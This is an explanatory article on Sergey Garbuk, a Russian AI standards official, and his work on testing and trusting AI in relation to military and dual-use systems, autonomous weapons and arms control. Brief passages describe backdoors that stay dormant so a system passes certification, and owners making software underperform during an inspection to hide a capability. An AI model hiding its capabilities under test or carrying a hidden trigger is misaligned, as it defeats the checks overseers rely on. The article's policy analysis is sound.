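# Sergey Garbuk's writing on military and dual-use artificial intelligence

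## Who is Sergey Garbuk, and what has he published on military AI?

Sergey Vladimirovich Garbuk is a Russian engineer and research manager whose main subject is how to test artificial intelligence (AI) and when to rely on it. He directs research projects at HSE University in Moscow and chairs TC 164, the technical committee that drafts Russia's national AI standards. He has also been a deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, the state agency for high-risk defence research. His traceable writing consists of a handful of technical papers, most of them about how well AI systems work and whether people can trust them.

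### Career

Garbuk earned a degree in radio engineering in 1987 from the Mozhaisky Military Engineering Institute, a Soviet military school, according to his HSE University staff profile, *Sergey Garbuk*. In 1993 he became a Candidate of Sciences, a Russian degree roughly equal to a PhD. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, a database of Russian scientific journals, gives the field as technical sciences (*Garbuk, Sergei Vladimirovich*). In 2004 he earned a degree in public administration from the Russian presidential academy that trained officials.

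He has been at HSE since 2018. His office looks for customers for the university's research, connects them with its departments and helps to put the results into use. He also coordinates the university's centre for commercialisation and technology transfer. He is therefore more a manager of applied research than a laboratory scientist or foreign-policy analyst, and much of his work concerns whether a finished system does what the customer ordered. His HSE profile does not list the Foundation post. The dates of that post are uncertain, so it is hard to say which of the Foundation's projects took place while he was there.

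Garbuk was one of two reviewers of the HSE report *Искусственный интеллект в России* ("Artificial Intelligence in Russia"), a survey of technologies and markets by Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky (2025).

### The Foundation and the standards committee

The Russian state set up the Advanced Research Foundation in late 2012, after lobbying by Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister then responsible for the defence industry. According to The Moscow Times' *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*, the Foundation had 30 staff in 2014, a third of the planned number. It was to receive 3.3 billion roubles (about $100 million) from the state that year, while DARPA, the US military research agency, had close to $3 billion. It had picked 12 main projects from 1,000 proposals submitted by companies and the public, and its reported interests included autonomous robots, drones and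 armoured exoskeletons. Igor Korotchenko, who edited the magazine *National Defense*, liked the idea of such an agency but told the newspaper that Russia lacked specialists who could spot promising areas. He thought most of the projects built on old research.

Four years later the Foundation was trying to influence how the whole military developed AI. AFPC, the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, reported that in March 2018 the Foundation proposed that the defence ministry standardise AI development along four lines:

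- image recognition
- speech recognition
- control of autonomous military systems
- information support for weapons over their life cycle

Only the control of autonomous systems comes close to what most people think of as "military AI". Information support over a weapon's life cycle mostly means keeping equipment in working order. It is unclear whether Garbuk contributed to the proposals, though they came from an agency where he held a senior post and they concern standards, which later became his main public role.

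TC 164 belongs to the civilian side of government. Such committees bring companies, universities and agencies together to draft national standards in one field, and the drafts go to Rosstandart, the federal standards agency. HSE University, in an announcement about the committee's work with India, traces TC 164 to a 2019 Rosstandart order. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a bulletin from a US research organisation that works for the Navy, credits its creation to the Russian Venture Company, a government-backed investment body, with support from Rosstandart and the industry ministry. Both accounts could be right if the company organised the committee and the agency signed the order. The committee first met on 6 August 2019, according to its slides for that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019).

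The committee's output is large and looks civilian. CNA noted that the committee published drafts of 36 standards in October 2021 and expected to develop more than 200 in time. The drafts covered clinical medicine, civil aircraft and their navigation, road transport, radiation sources, aerospace imaging and AI in general. Some of the committee's work consists of adopting foreign standards. For example, the Institute of the Information Society used its own translation of an international standard to prepare one on assessing the impact of an AI system, which took effect on 1 May 2026.

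The committee also does work beyond drafting, including the Indian project. Under a memorandum signed in 2023, TC 164, an Indo-Russian technology chamber and the Russian software association RUSSOFT produced white papers on conformity assessment, the testing or certification that shows whether a system meets a standard. They chose healthcare and agriculture as pilot industries. According to HSE's announcement, they plan to develop quality measures for AI in both, including comparisons with a human operator, then open a joint testing laboratory and promote the methods in international standards bodies.

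### Dual-use AI, autonomous weapons and human control

Dual-use AI means AI methods, data or systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. *Hacking the Future*, a chapter from PIR Center, a Russian institute for international security, describes how technologies meant for medicine, industry or ecology end up in weapons and military equipment. Military research also finds civilian uses, as with the internet, which began as DARPA research. Image recognition is a good example of dual-use AI, because a program that counts lorries at a port in satellite pictures needs little change to count tanks at a depot. It appears in both the military and civilian sides of Garbuk's career. The Foundation wanted it standardised for the defence ministry, and TC 164 has drafted standards for AI in aerospace imaging.

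An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, as does Vadim Kozyulin, who heads a research centre at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Much military AI falls outside this definition. Dmitry Stefanovich, a security researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, lists logistics, technical maintenance and the missile attack warning system among the areas where Russia's forces use AI or plan to. A warning system does not itself fire at anything, though a bad output from one could be catastrophic.

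Human control is a person's ability to direct, limit or stop what a weapon does. The fear that AI will weaken this control recurs in the diplomatic debate. A collection of papers on military AI from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and two research centres lists weaker human control, along with accidents and faster conflicts, as a danger to international peace. The degree of control can vary on a single machine. In 2021 the Russian Navy was testing underwater robots to guard ports against saboteurs. CNA, summarising a report in the newspaper *Izvestia*, noted that the robots could work with a human in the loop or entirely on their own. If such a robot carries a weapon, whether it counts as autonomous depends partly on how its operators have set it up.

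### What he has published

No article under Garbuk's name has been found at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign policy think tank that publishes outside experts and would be a likely place for his views on these matters. His name does not appear on RIAC's pages for its AI project and *International Dimensions of Technology Policy*, but both show only a selection of texts, so he may still have written for the council. RIAC is close to the state. Igor Ivanov, a former foreign minister, was chief editor of its 2018 working paper on AI, and its authors include people from state institutions, including Kozyulin and Stefanovich. It publishes for diplomats and scholars of international relations, and its technology programme studies the policies of countries that matter to Russia.

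The RIAC texts that a reader might mistake for Garbuk's are by other people, so they are not evidence of his views. Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018) wrote working paper no. 44, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of AI Technologies"). Stefanovich wrote the council's article on AI and nuclear weapons.

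His confirmed papers appeared in engineering journals and proceedings, and none has "military" or "weapon" in its title. The following account of them is based only on titles, keywords and one abstract, which are enough to identify his subjects but not his arguments.

In 2017 Garbuk published *Интеллектуальные автоматизированные средства тематической обработки информации в системах безопасности* in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*, a Russian journal for AI researchers. The title refers to automated tools that extract information on a given subject from data for use in security systems. The keywords include "intelligent security tasks" and how well a system solves them, so the paper seems to be about what AI can do in security work and how to judge the results. Of his confirmed papers, this is the closest to defence, but the Russian word for security, *bezopasnost*, also means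 safety and can apply to factory alarms as well as border surveillance.

The same year, he and R. N. Bakeev published an article on "competitive quality assessment" of intelligent data-processing technologies in *Problemy Upravleniya*, a journal on control and management. The title suggests that the article is about comparing rival technologies through direct competition. Both defence customers and hospitals could use such a contest to choose a supplier.

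In 2020, Garbuk published another article in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*, seven pages on the distinctive features of the concept of "trust" as applied to AI. Math-Net.Ru lists only this article and the two from 2017 under his name, but the database covers a limited set of journals, so its list may be incomplete.

Garbuk is believed to have written a book with A. M. Gubinsky, in about 2020, on the AI strategies of leading countries and their military applications. It would be his most direct treatment of competition between states and of AI in armed forces, and the most relevant source on his military views. Its authorship, exact title and date remain unconfirmed, so it cannot yet serve as evidence of what he thinks.

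Garbuk's four-page paper *Задачи информационной безопасности систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Information Security Tasks of AI Systems") appeared in 2023 in the proceedings of a conference on secure information technologies, published by Bauman Moscow State Technical University. The abstract concerns problems specific to machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data. Garbuk divides the tasks into scientific, technical and regulatory ones. He wants to remove two risks, that a system stops working properly and that someone compromises its data, and says this would make AI more effective in use. Both risks would also concern an army, but the abstract does not mention the military.

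In 2023 or the first half of 2024, Garbuk gave a short statement for a general audience in HSE's announcement of the Indian white papers. He proposed standardised testing for AI used where a wrong decision can endanger life and health. The systems discussed in the announcement were for clinics and farms.

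## What does he expect AI to do in armed forces, and how far does he trust it with weapons?

Garbuk has talked about military AI mainly as a substitute for a skilled operator, such as someone who controls a vehicle or watches a crowd. In his known writing and reported statements, he doesn't say whether he would let such a system decide to fire. He has published a general test for when to rely on AI, with medical diagnosis, driverless transport and security systems as examples. Readers would have to apply the test to weapons themselves, and it fits some weapons badly.

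### The uses he names

His most direct remarks date from 2015, when he was a deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the Foundation was preparing to develop an artificial operator, a system that would take over mental work from people. According to Sputnik's English-language report, *He'll Be Back*, he said it could "run military hardware", spot terrorists in a crowd or work as an air traffic controller. RUSSOFT's *Russia hopes to create robots with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* (2015) gives the first of these as "control combat engineering", probably a clumsy translation of the same Russian words. Running military hardware could mean driving a supply lorry or firing a tank's gun, and neither report makes clear which he meant.

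The Foundation's plan started from jobs that people already do, as in all three examples. The Foundation would list tasks that people do well and machines do badly. Garbuk expected 30 to 40 of them, including recognising faces, recognising people by their walk and making decisions in unpredictable circumstances. The Foundation would then run a standing competition in these tasks. It would define levels of skill and name anyone who reached a level as the winner in that branch of AI. Garbuk added that the Foundation never launched a project without clear interest from an end customer, and that it talked first to the defence industry, law enforcement and civilian companies.

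These are examples, and he does not seem to have published a classification of military uses. The nearest thing is in his slides for TC 164's first meeting in 2019, which mention defence but give no military tasks for AI. One slide shows twelve fields in which human operators work, including defence. Another gives sample tasks for AI in eight sectors, such as diagnosis in medicine and catching traffic offences in transport, but defence is not one of the eight. The tasks for security are establishing who people are and spotting signs of unlawful acts or intentions. A third slide links the committee's work to the state armaments programme through a plan for standardising defence products.

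The slides do contain a distinction that helps to sort military AI. Garbuk separates systems that replace a human operator from systems that help with data people handle poorly. Replacement suits tasks that a qualified person can already do well, given enough time, mostly with data that resemble what people see or hear. Systems of the other kind deal with data that have a great many dimensions or that correspond to none of the human senses. On this scheme, a program that finds vehicles in photographs would replace an analyst, while one that sorts thousands of overlapping radar signals would do something no analyst could do unaided. (The military examples are not his.)

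Garbuk said in 2015 that Russia's robots did not yet have AI but that scientists were very close to it. His only evidence that they were close, at least in RUSSOFT's account, was that research had continued without a break since the 1960s. This is weak evidence, since fifty years of research without the desired result could equally mean that the problem is hard.

By 2019 he was stressing the obstacles. He listed three reasons why people do not trust AI: nobody can guarantee its quality, its decision-making is opaque, and it is vulnerable to "adversarial" attacks, in which someone alters an input to make the system err. AI therefore has only limited use in critical tasks, according to his slides. He may have grown more cautious, but his job had also changed. In 2015 he was speaking for an agency with a programme to promote, and in 2019 he was explaining why Russia needed AI standards.

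### How the 2015 forecast turned out

Garbuk expected results in seven to ten years, or between 2022 and 2025. The two reports differ on what he predicted. In Sputnik's version, Russian scientists would offer "a first glimpse" of an advanced AI system, while in RUSSOFT's, Russia would have its own robots driven by advanced AI. Neither outlet quotes the forecast directly, so it is hard to tell which is closer to his words.

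His guess was a good one for AI in general. General-purpose systems improved enormously within those years, and face recognition is now an ordinary police tool. But he was talking about Russia, and about machines that replace operators, including military ones, and there his guess has held up less well.

Three years after the forecast, Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military technology, collected claims from Russian officials and manufacturers in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018). The Su-35 fighter could reportedly match its available weapons to potential targets. An underwater vehicle called Galtel, reportedly equipped with AI, had hunted for unexploded ordnance in the Syrian port of Tartus. The Foundation was using an unmanned ground vehicle, the Nerekhta, to test how such machines could work with other ground and aerial robots. Bendett thought Western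 and Chinese work was well ahead of Russia's in funding and practical results. He saw electronic warfare as the one field where Russia might give Western armies reason for alarm.

Bendett (2023) reports in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that the Russian defence ministry saw AI in 2023 as a tool for decision-making and a key element in managing uncrewed systems, and that its guiding approach was to keep a human in the loop. Under that approach AI assists the operator, whereas Garbuk had expected it to replace the operator. This does not prove that Russian engineers were unable to build a replacement, since a ministry can keep a person in charge of a machine that could operate without one.

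Later assessments are mixed. Wu Qiong (2025), a lecturer at Ningxia University in China, found in an article on Russia's militarisation of AI that Russia had developed a strategy and management bodies for military AI and was using projects in combat. Wu also expected Western technology restrictions, outdated chips and the loss of skilled people to hold the work back. In March 2026 the researcher Andrey Zubarev likewise pointed to a shortage of computing infrastructure and dependence on foreign chips. According to the Gaidar Institute's *Andrey Zubarev* (2026), he saw a risk that Russia would fall systematically behind in military AI.

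Russia has used military AI in the field, as the weak version of Garbuk's forecast held, but the strong version probably has not come true. The ministry keeps a human in the loop and the industry is short of chips, so both are some way from the artificial operator he described.

### Did he help to write the 2018 proposal?

In March 2018 the Foundation made a four-line proposal for standardising military AI. Bendett reported it in his 2018 article and again on the podcast Mind Matters (2020), where he described the four lines as principles for how AI should develop in Russia. The proposal would be further evidence of Garbuk's views if he contributed to it, but no known source connects him with it. He moved to HSE University in 2018 and may already have left the Foundation when it made the proposal.

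There is some circumstantial evidence in his slides for TC 164 a year later, where three of the four lines reappear among the standards. The committee planned standards for measuring how well systems recognise aerospace images and how well they recognise speech, including spoken commands. It also planned one on AI in interactive technical manuals, under the heading of life-cycle support for products. The fourth line, control of autonomous military systems, has no counterpart there, perhaps because it didn't belong in a civilian committee.

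This overlap does not show that he wrote the proposal. Image and speech recognition were obvious choices for any such list at the time. Life-cycle support is less obvious, so that match is a little more suggestive, but he could have picked up the idea from colleagues or from the institute that was to draft the standard.

### What he means by trust

Garbuk's approach to trust starts from measurement. Garbuk (2018), in *Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness*, proposed a separate field called "Applied Intellimetry", a set of methods for measuring how well intelligent systems work. In the 2019 slides he defined quality as the degree to which a system's important characteristics meet the customer's requirements for a particular task. He then set three conditions for a trusted system:

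1. **Functionality:** its ability at the task exceeds a set threshold, for example by being no worse than a qualified human operator.
2. **Safety:** its operation creates no unacceptable threats to users, third parties or the environment.
3. **Predictability:** it meets the first two conditions, with a set probability, under all possible operating conditions.

To test functionality, a tester gives the same sample data to a qualified person and to the AI system, measures how each performs and checks the results against the quality requirements. If the system meets them, it gets a certificate. This is close to the Foundation's 2015 competition, except that a person is now tested on the same data.

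The slides also describe another approach, which bases trust mainly on how developers build a system. Garbuk's example is IBM's August 2018 proposal that suppliers publish a declaration covering matters such as fairness, explainability and resistance to attack. Namiot and Ilyushin give a reason for this approach in *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems*. They argue that almost none of the risks to trust, such as unstable results, failure to generalise and hidden backdoors, has a complete method of assessment. They therefore suggest that an assessor could check whether the developers took measures against known risks.

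Both approaches can miss faults that would worry an army. A backdoor can stay inactive until a particular trigger appears, so a system that contains one could get a perfect score on Garbuk's test. Checking the developers' precautions could lead a buyer to approve a bad product from a careful team. The two checks catch different faults, so a sensible buyer would want both.

A year after the slides, Garbuk (2020) argued in *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence* that the history of the word "trust" in the human sciences limits how far people can properly apply it to AI or to information technology in general. He warns that ignoring these limits may be dangerous when people use "trustworthy" AI for especially critical tasks. He does not explain in the abstract how the harm would come about, but we can imagine an example. An officer who trusts a sergeant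 expects the sergeant to notice when something looks odd, and to ask about it. The officer may expect the same of a recognition program certified as "trustworthy", even though the certificate gives no grounds for it.

According to the Gaidar Institute, Russian law requires critical systems to use only domestically produced "trusted models". If a model qualifies mainly by being Russian, the label doesn't show that it works as well as a qualified person or that it will behave predictably in the field.

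### An illustration: finding tanks in aerial photographs

Garbuk does not apply his conditions to weapons, so the following example and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an army wants a program that finds tanks in aerial photographs. It tests the program and an experienced analyst on the same 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a tank.

| | Analyst | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
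| False alarms, out of 9,900 pictures without a tank | 20 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 82% | 49% |

Whether the program passes on functionality depends on how the customer will use it. It misses half as many tanks as the analyst does, which matters most if a person will check every alert before anyone acts on it. But about half of its alerts are wrong, so it would be unsuitable for aiming a missile. Garbuk's definition of quality handles this well because it ties the threshold to a particular task. Under that definition, a certificate for one use should not carry over to the other, even though the software is identical.

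Safety is harder to define for weapons. A false alarm in a missile may kill a tractor driver, whereas one on an intelligence map wastes an analyst's time. The condition rules out unacceptable threats to third parties, which presumably covers the driver. But a weapon is meant to threaten someone, and Garbuk does not say how to separate the threats a customer wants from those it must not accept. Someone would have to write that part of the condition for weapons, probably based on the laws of war.

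To be predictable, a program must give the same results in snow, at dusk, through smoke and with tanks under camouflage nets. An analyst who has never seen a tank in snow will probably still recognise one, but a program trained only on summer pictures may not. Testing it on more summer pictures will not reveal this weakness.

The example is also of the easier of Garbuk's two kinds of system, the kind that can be compared with a competent person. In electronic warfare, where Bendett expected the biggest and fastest progress, the data are signals that people handle poorly. Doing better than a human there proves very little, so the threshold has to be based on something else, such as the performance of equipment already in service.

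### Would the tests hold against an enemy?

A laboratory test may not predict how a system will perform in war. The European Defence Agency writes in its guidance on trustworthy military AI that developers build models in test environments cut off from the real world, and typically train and test them on only a few curated datasets. The agency recommends a ten-step process for building and checking military systems, with a review and testing period after each phase.

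Garbuk comes closest to an answer in *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems* (2025), where he asks which features of the environment a tester has to vary so that the results represent the planned conditions of use. He proposes breaking a system's work into elementary intellectual functions, modelled on the structure of human intelligence. Functions in the same class would share requirements for how much the test conditions must vary. A tester could then look up which factors matter for, say, recognising a shape, instead of guessing again for every product.

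Some rough arithmetic (again not his) shows how choosing the right factors could make testing more practical. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If season, light, weather and terrain each have three settings, there are 81 combinations, and testing them all to that standard takes 243,000 trials. If the classification shows that one of the four factors makes no difference, the total drops to 81,000.

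However, the method deals with the environment, while an enemy will look for the combination of conditions that fools the program. Once he finds it, he can use it every time, so an error rate averaged over many conditions is a poor guide to the rate in battle. A certificate may be unreliable within a few months if the enemy has spent that time trying out decoys.

In 2019 Garbuk named deliberate attacks among the reasons for distrust. The committee planned standards for how well neural networks withstand such attacks, but the slides give no date for these standards, although they give dates for many other items. Neither the slides nor the abstract of the 2025 article explains how to test against an opponent who adapts. Bendett reported that in 2018 the Russian military was debating whether AI-driven combat machines were too fallible and unpredictable, and whether enemy hackers might disable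 them or turn them against Russian forces.

### Human control

Garbuk has said very little about human control, and he has no known statements about human control of weapons. His 2019 slides list loss of control as one of six kinds of AI risk, alongside social, economic, ethical, operational and security risks, without further explanation.

In 2015 Garbuk dismissed the idea that intelligent machines would take over the world, in remarks that Sputnik contrasted with warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He called the scenario unsubstantiated and complained that doomsday films spread "an unscientific notion" and hamper technological progress. These remarks don't show what he thinks about an officer having only two seconds to stop a missile, which is much closer to what diplomats mean by losing control.

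Garbuk's talk of replacing the operator doesn't show whether he would let AI fire without human approval, since an artificial operator could drive a vehicle or read images while a person still approves every shot. Bendett reported that Russia's official position in 2018 stressed the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control", and Garbuk is not on record as supporting or opposing that position.

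His test cannot fill the gap, because it measures whether a machine does a job as well as a person, and the dispute over autonomous weapons is largely about who should make the decision. A higher score for the machine would not persuade someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill. The test also examines the person and the machine separately. An army that is serious about keeping a human in the loop would have to test the two together, because a tired operator who approves every proposal on the screen may add nothing to the machine's own score.

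## How does he see dual-use AI, competition between states and the chances of agreed limits?

Garbuk has no known statement on controlling dual-use AI, on how Russia compares with its rivals, or on arms control. His general view of risk is that technical standards, and tests against them, can deal with much of it. Only some of what states are arguing about in Geneva can be tested this way. He also developed the idea mostly for civilian products, so applying it to weapons treaties is inference.

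Garbuk states this idea most plainly in the title of a two-page conference paper, *Стандартизация как механизм устранения рисков при создании и применении систем искусственного интеллекта* (2023) ("Standardisation as a Mechanism for Removing Risks in the Creation and Use of AI Systems"). "Removing" is a strong word, since a standard usually only reduces a risk. At the Russian Standardization Institute, he has also presented a methodology for managing the quality of AI-based information systems, with methods adapted to machine learning.

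### Dual-use risk

The risks Garbuk discusses are mostly problems for a system's customer, such as breakdowns or tampered data. People who worry about dual use fear instead that a system will work well for someone who was never supposed to have it.

Standards help much less with this second problem. If a laboratory certifies a program that finds vehicles in satellite pictures, a port authority and an army can both buy it with more confidence, and the army can skip some of its own testing. Civilian AI should still be tested, but quality standards cannot replace controls on who may have the technology. Garbuk is not on record as favouring or opposing such controls.

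Vadim Kozyulin, the Diplomatic Academy researcher, doubts that armies have much choice about adopting new technology. In his 2019 report on military AI for PIR Center, he describes a "technological dictate", under which emerging technologies have to be used in new or modernised weapons. In his slides for a seminar in April 2026, he gives historical examples: railways and the telegraph led to Germany's Schlieffen Plan for a short war, machine guns and artillery led to the trenches, and aircraft led to the Italian general Giulio Douhet's theory of strategic bombing.

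If Kozyulin is right, attempts to keep civilian AI out of weapons will mostly fail. Anna Nadibaidze, who studies Russian military AI, disagrees. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), she argues that no technology follows a fixed path and that policymakers decide how to use it. Kozyulin's own examples are consistent with her view, since France also had railways and telegraphs but had a different war plan.

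Civilian technology has not always passed smoothly to Russia's forces. In 2018 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, urged civilian and military scientists to develop AI together. Almost four years later, Nadibaidze found that cooperation with industry on dual-use technology was still underdeveloped.

Components have travelled more easily. Bondar (2026) examined 705 parts relevant to AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, that had been recovered from Russian unmanned systems. Companies with headquarters in the United States had made more than half of them, including 69% of the memory and 57% of the processors. Chinese companies had made less than 9%. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics. (The figures show who made the parts, not who sold them to Russia.)

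Russia obtained these parts despite Western export restrictions, which suggests that dual-use AI is hard to control through its components. Software is even harder to control, because a trained model is a file and a copy works as well as the original.

### Competition between states

The unconfirmed book with A. M. Gubinsky would be the obvious place to look for Garbuk's comparison of the United States, China and Russia. Without it, no ranking of countries can safely be attributed to him.

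The choice of measure matters a great deal here, because Russia looks strong on some and weak on others. Nadibaidze gives several:

| Measure | Russia |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's robotics patents, 2005–2019 | about 2% |
| Share of the world's military robotics patents, 2005–2019 | about 17% |
| Publications on AI or machine learning | outside the top ten countries |
| Planned government investment in AI up to 2024 | 5.26 billion roubles (about $70 million) |
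| Advanced Research Foundation budget, 2021 | about $63 million |

Russia looks like one of the leaders in military robots if judged by patents, but a patent shows only that someone filed an idea. Nadibaidze also reports that most of Russia's unmanned vehicles were still in development and that those in use were remotely operated. The spending figures are very small for a country that hoped to rival the United States.

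Garbuk's work on testing suggests that a better measure would be to give rival systems the same task and compare their scores. This would work well for face recognition but not for most weapons, because states do not let each other test them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on patents, budgets and wreckage.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) held that Russia had no chance of catching up with the United States and China, even if it made AI its highest priority, though it could lead locally in certain areas. China published its first national AI strategy in 2017, two years before Russia did. According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), the Chinese strategy called for the country's AI applications to match the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Russia made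 AI a priority of its state armaments programme in 2021, and its defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022.

President Vladimir Putin argued in 2020 that Russia needed military AI to counter American and NATO advantages. Nadibaidze lists domestic reasons too, including a very long border to patrol and a falling number of military personnel. A shortage of soldiers would still give Russia a reason to want robots if its rivals agreed to give theirs up, so Russia may be less willing to accept mutual limits than if its only aim were to counter those rivals.

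In his known texts, Garbuk does not say what Russia should do about any of this, but his committee's work shows one approach. Ignatev (2024), in slides for a talk at Moscow State University, describes TC 164 as the Russian "mirror" of SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards, and reports that SC 42 had published 25 standards by March 2024 and was working on 31 more. American and Chinese experts also take part in SC 42. A country that is behind in chips and money can still influence how everyone tests AI if its engineers take part and write good drafts. It is unclear whether Garbuk sees this work as competition.

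### Russia's position and other Russian views

Russia's official position is that existing international law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze writes that in the UN talks up to 2021, Russia's delegation opposed both a ban and any other new regulation. It argued that future autonomous weapons would avoid some human mistakes and could be more reliable than people, if they had adequate data. It also warned against "hasty decisions that could hinder technological progress". Garbuk made a slightly similar complaint in 2015, but about doomsday films, which he said hamper progress.

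The same delegation accepted the need for human control over machines, and officials in Russia have not all taken the same position. Shoigu announced in 2021 that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could fight autonomously, although its diplomats had told the UN that such weapons did not yet exist. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, had called for regulation of military AI. Vitaly Davydov, a deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, said in 2020 that combat robots would save soldiers' lives but that people would always have to set their tasks and control their actions. Davydov's remarks are the closest to a statement on the subject from Garbuk's old agency, but Garbuk had left by then and his own view can't be inferred from them.

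Russia's working definition of an autonomous weapon system covers unmanned equipment that "is not a munition" and that works by remote control, autonomously or both. A remotely controlled mine-clearing robot could therefore count. But a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, would seem to be excluded even if it picked the target itself. One of the best-known suspected uses of an autonomous weapon involved such a drone, the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, though it is unclear whether it was operating autonomously. The definition needs clarifying, and settling definitions is much of a standards committee's work.

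Kozyulin's position is partly compatible with the official one. In an article for RIAC, he warned that military AI creates new threats and that states must identify them in time. At the April 2026 seminar, according to PIR Center (2026), he said that AI is "merely a tool" and that responsibility for killing with it lies solely with humans. A Russian diplomat could agree and add that the laws of war already hold people responsible. Garbuk's work deals with an earlier stage, when someone has to decide whether a weapon is fit for use.

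Dmitry Stefanovich is more concerned with relations between nuclear powers. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, considers rapid technological progress together with worsening international relations. Garbuk's tests would not help much with this kind of danger, and a system that passed them might even add to it. For example, a program that found mobile missile launchers very reliably could make their owner afraid of losing them, and so more tempted to fire first. (The example is not Stefanovich's.)

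Some Russian specialists think the law is already inadequate. In 2022 CNA published a translation of a Russian article arguing that military AI was developing far faster than domestic and international regulation.

Advocates of binding rules, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, want new prohibitions. Since 2021 the Committee has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those designed to attack people. Garbuk's approach could help with the first ban, since predictability is one of his conditions for a trusted system, but not with the second, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

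### Could standards do some of the work of a treaty?

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued in 2026 that technical standards are one part of governing military AI. PIR Center notes that there are no universal standards for military digital technology.

Two states could agree that an autonomous weapon must mistake a marked ambulance for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters, but interpret that limit very differently. One might test on clear photographs taken at noon, and the other on blurred video with half of the vehicle behind a wall. A standard would give the limit a shared meaning by fixing the test conditions, the number of trials and what counts as a mistake.

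A standard becomes binding when a law or a contract requires it, and a defence ministry can refuse to buy anything that fails. This answers the usual objection that standards are voluntary, but not the accompanying one that most are written for civilian products.

TC 164's pilot projects with India are civilian and do not cover how to test weapons. Russia has separate standards for military equipment, and in 2023 it revived a journal about them, *Стандартизация военной техники* ("Standardisation of Military Equipment"), founded by the defence ministry and Rosstandart. The Russian Standardization Institute publishes the journal and also helps to supervise TC 164, so methods could pass between civilian and military standards work. It is not known whether Garbuk's methods have done so.

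Military standards have had limited results in Russia so far. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dense set of standards for command systems, covering terminology, architecture, the integration of hardware with software, and information management. The standards gave these systems a coherent structure but did not by themselves overcome the institutional and methodological problems that still make the systems hard to connect. Standards will probably do less between armies that distrust each other, since they could not solve these problems within one army, where commanders can give orders.

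Verification is a bigger problem than either half of the usual objection. Garbuk's tests check whether a system is good enough, and a good score proves that it can do the task. Suppliers want their systems to pass, so they have every reason to show them at their best. A ban on a capability reverses this incentive. If the ban covers systems that choose their own targets, the owner wants the inspector to see a system that can't. The owner can easily make the software perform badly during an inspection, so a bad score doesn't prove that the system lacks the capability.

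Even an honest inspection of a drone's software goes out of date quickly, because it covers only the version installed that day. A count of tanks stays useful for longer, since the number is unlikely to double overnight. The Russian Navy's port-guarding robots would look the same from outside whether or not a human was in the loop. Garbuk does not address this problem in his known work, and nobody has a complete answer to it.

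Standards therefore look more useful for building confidence than for policing a ban. Miotto (2024), in *Венский документ 2011 года и использование искусственного интеллекта в военном деле* ("The Vienna Document 2011 and the Use of AI in Military Affairs"), discusses confidence-building measures as a response to misperception, unintended escalation and the spread of military AI. The Vienna Document is an agreement under which European and other states exchange information about their forces and allow inspections. Under a similar arrangement for AI, states could explain how they test their weapons, or invite observers to a trial, without handing over code. A shared standard would help observers understand the trial, though they would still have to trust that the army uses the system it showed them.

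Such an arrangement would also need a forum that Russia accepts. Russian diplomats call the international REAIM summits on "responsible" military AI destructive, and complain that a narrow circle will write standards there and impose them on everyone else. That complaint applies less to international standards bodies, because Russia is already a member and TC 164 represents it on AI. However, those bodies mostly deal with civilian products, so Russia and the other states would first have to agree either to discuss weapons there or to use their test methods elsewhere.

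### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, so although the decision moves it away from its earlier opposition to any new regulation, the shift may be small.

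Garbuk has made no known comment on the decision, so the following is an inference from his work on testing, which ties quality to a particular task and a measurable threshold. On that approach, the experts should find it easiest to agree on how states test weapons before using them, how reliable a weapon must be and in what conditions it may operate. Human control should be much harder to agree on, because there is no accepted way to measure whether an officer who approves a strike has judged it or just pressed the button.

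This prediction is plausible, but if it came true it would be only weak evidence for his ideas. Testing rules are the easiest for a reluctant state to accept, since most armies test their weapons anyway. Diplomats unfamiliar with his work would probably expect the same outcome.

His approach also suggests that how precise an agreement is may matter more than whether it is binding. A nonbinding agreement that specified exact test methods could change what defence ministries buy, while a binding treaty that required "appropriate" human control would let each state carry on as before. I expect advocates of a treaty to reply that armies drop voluntary tests when a war is going badly and the tests matter most.
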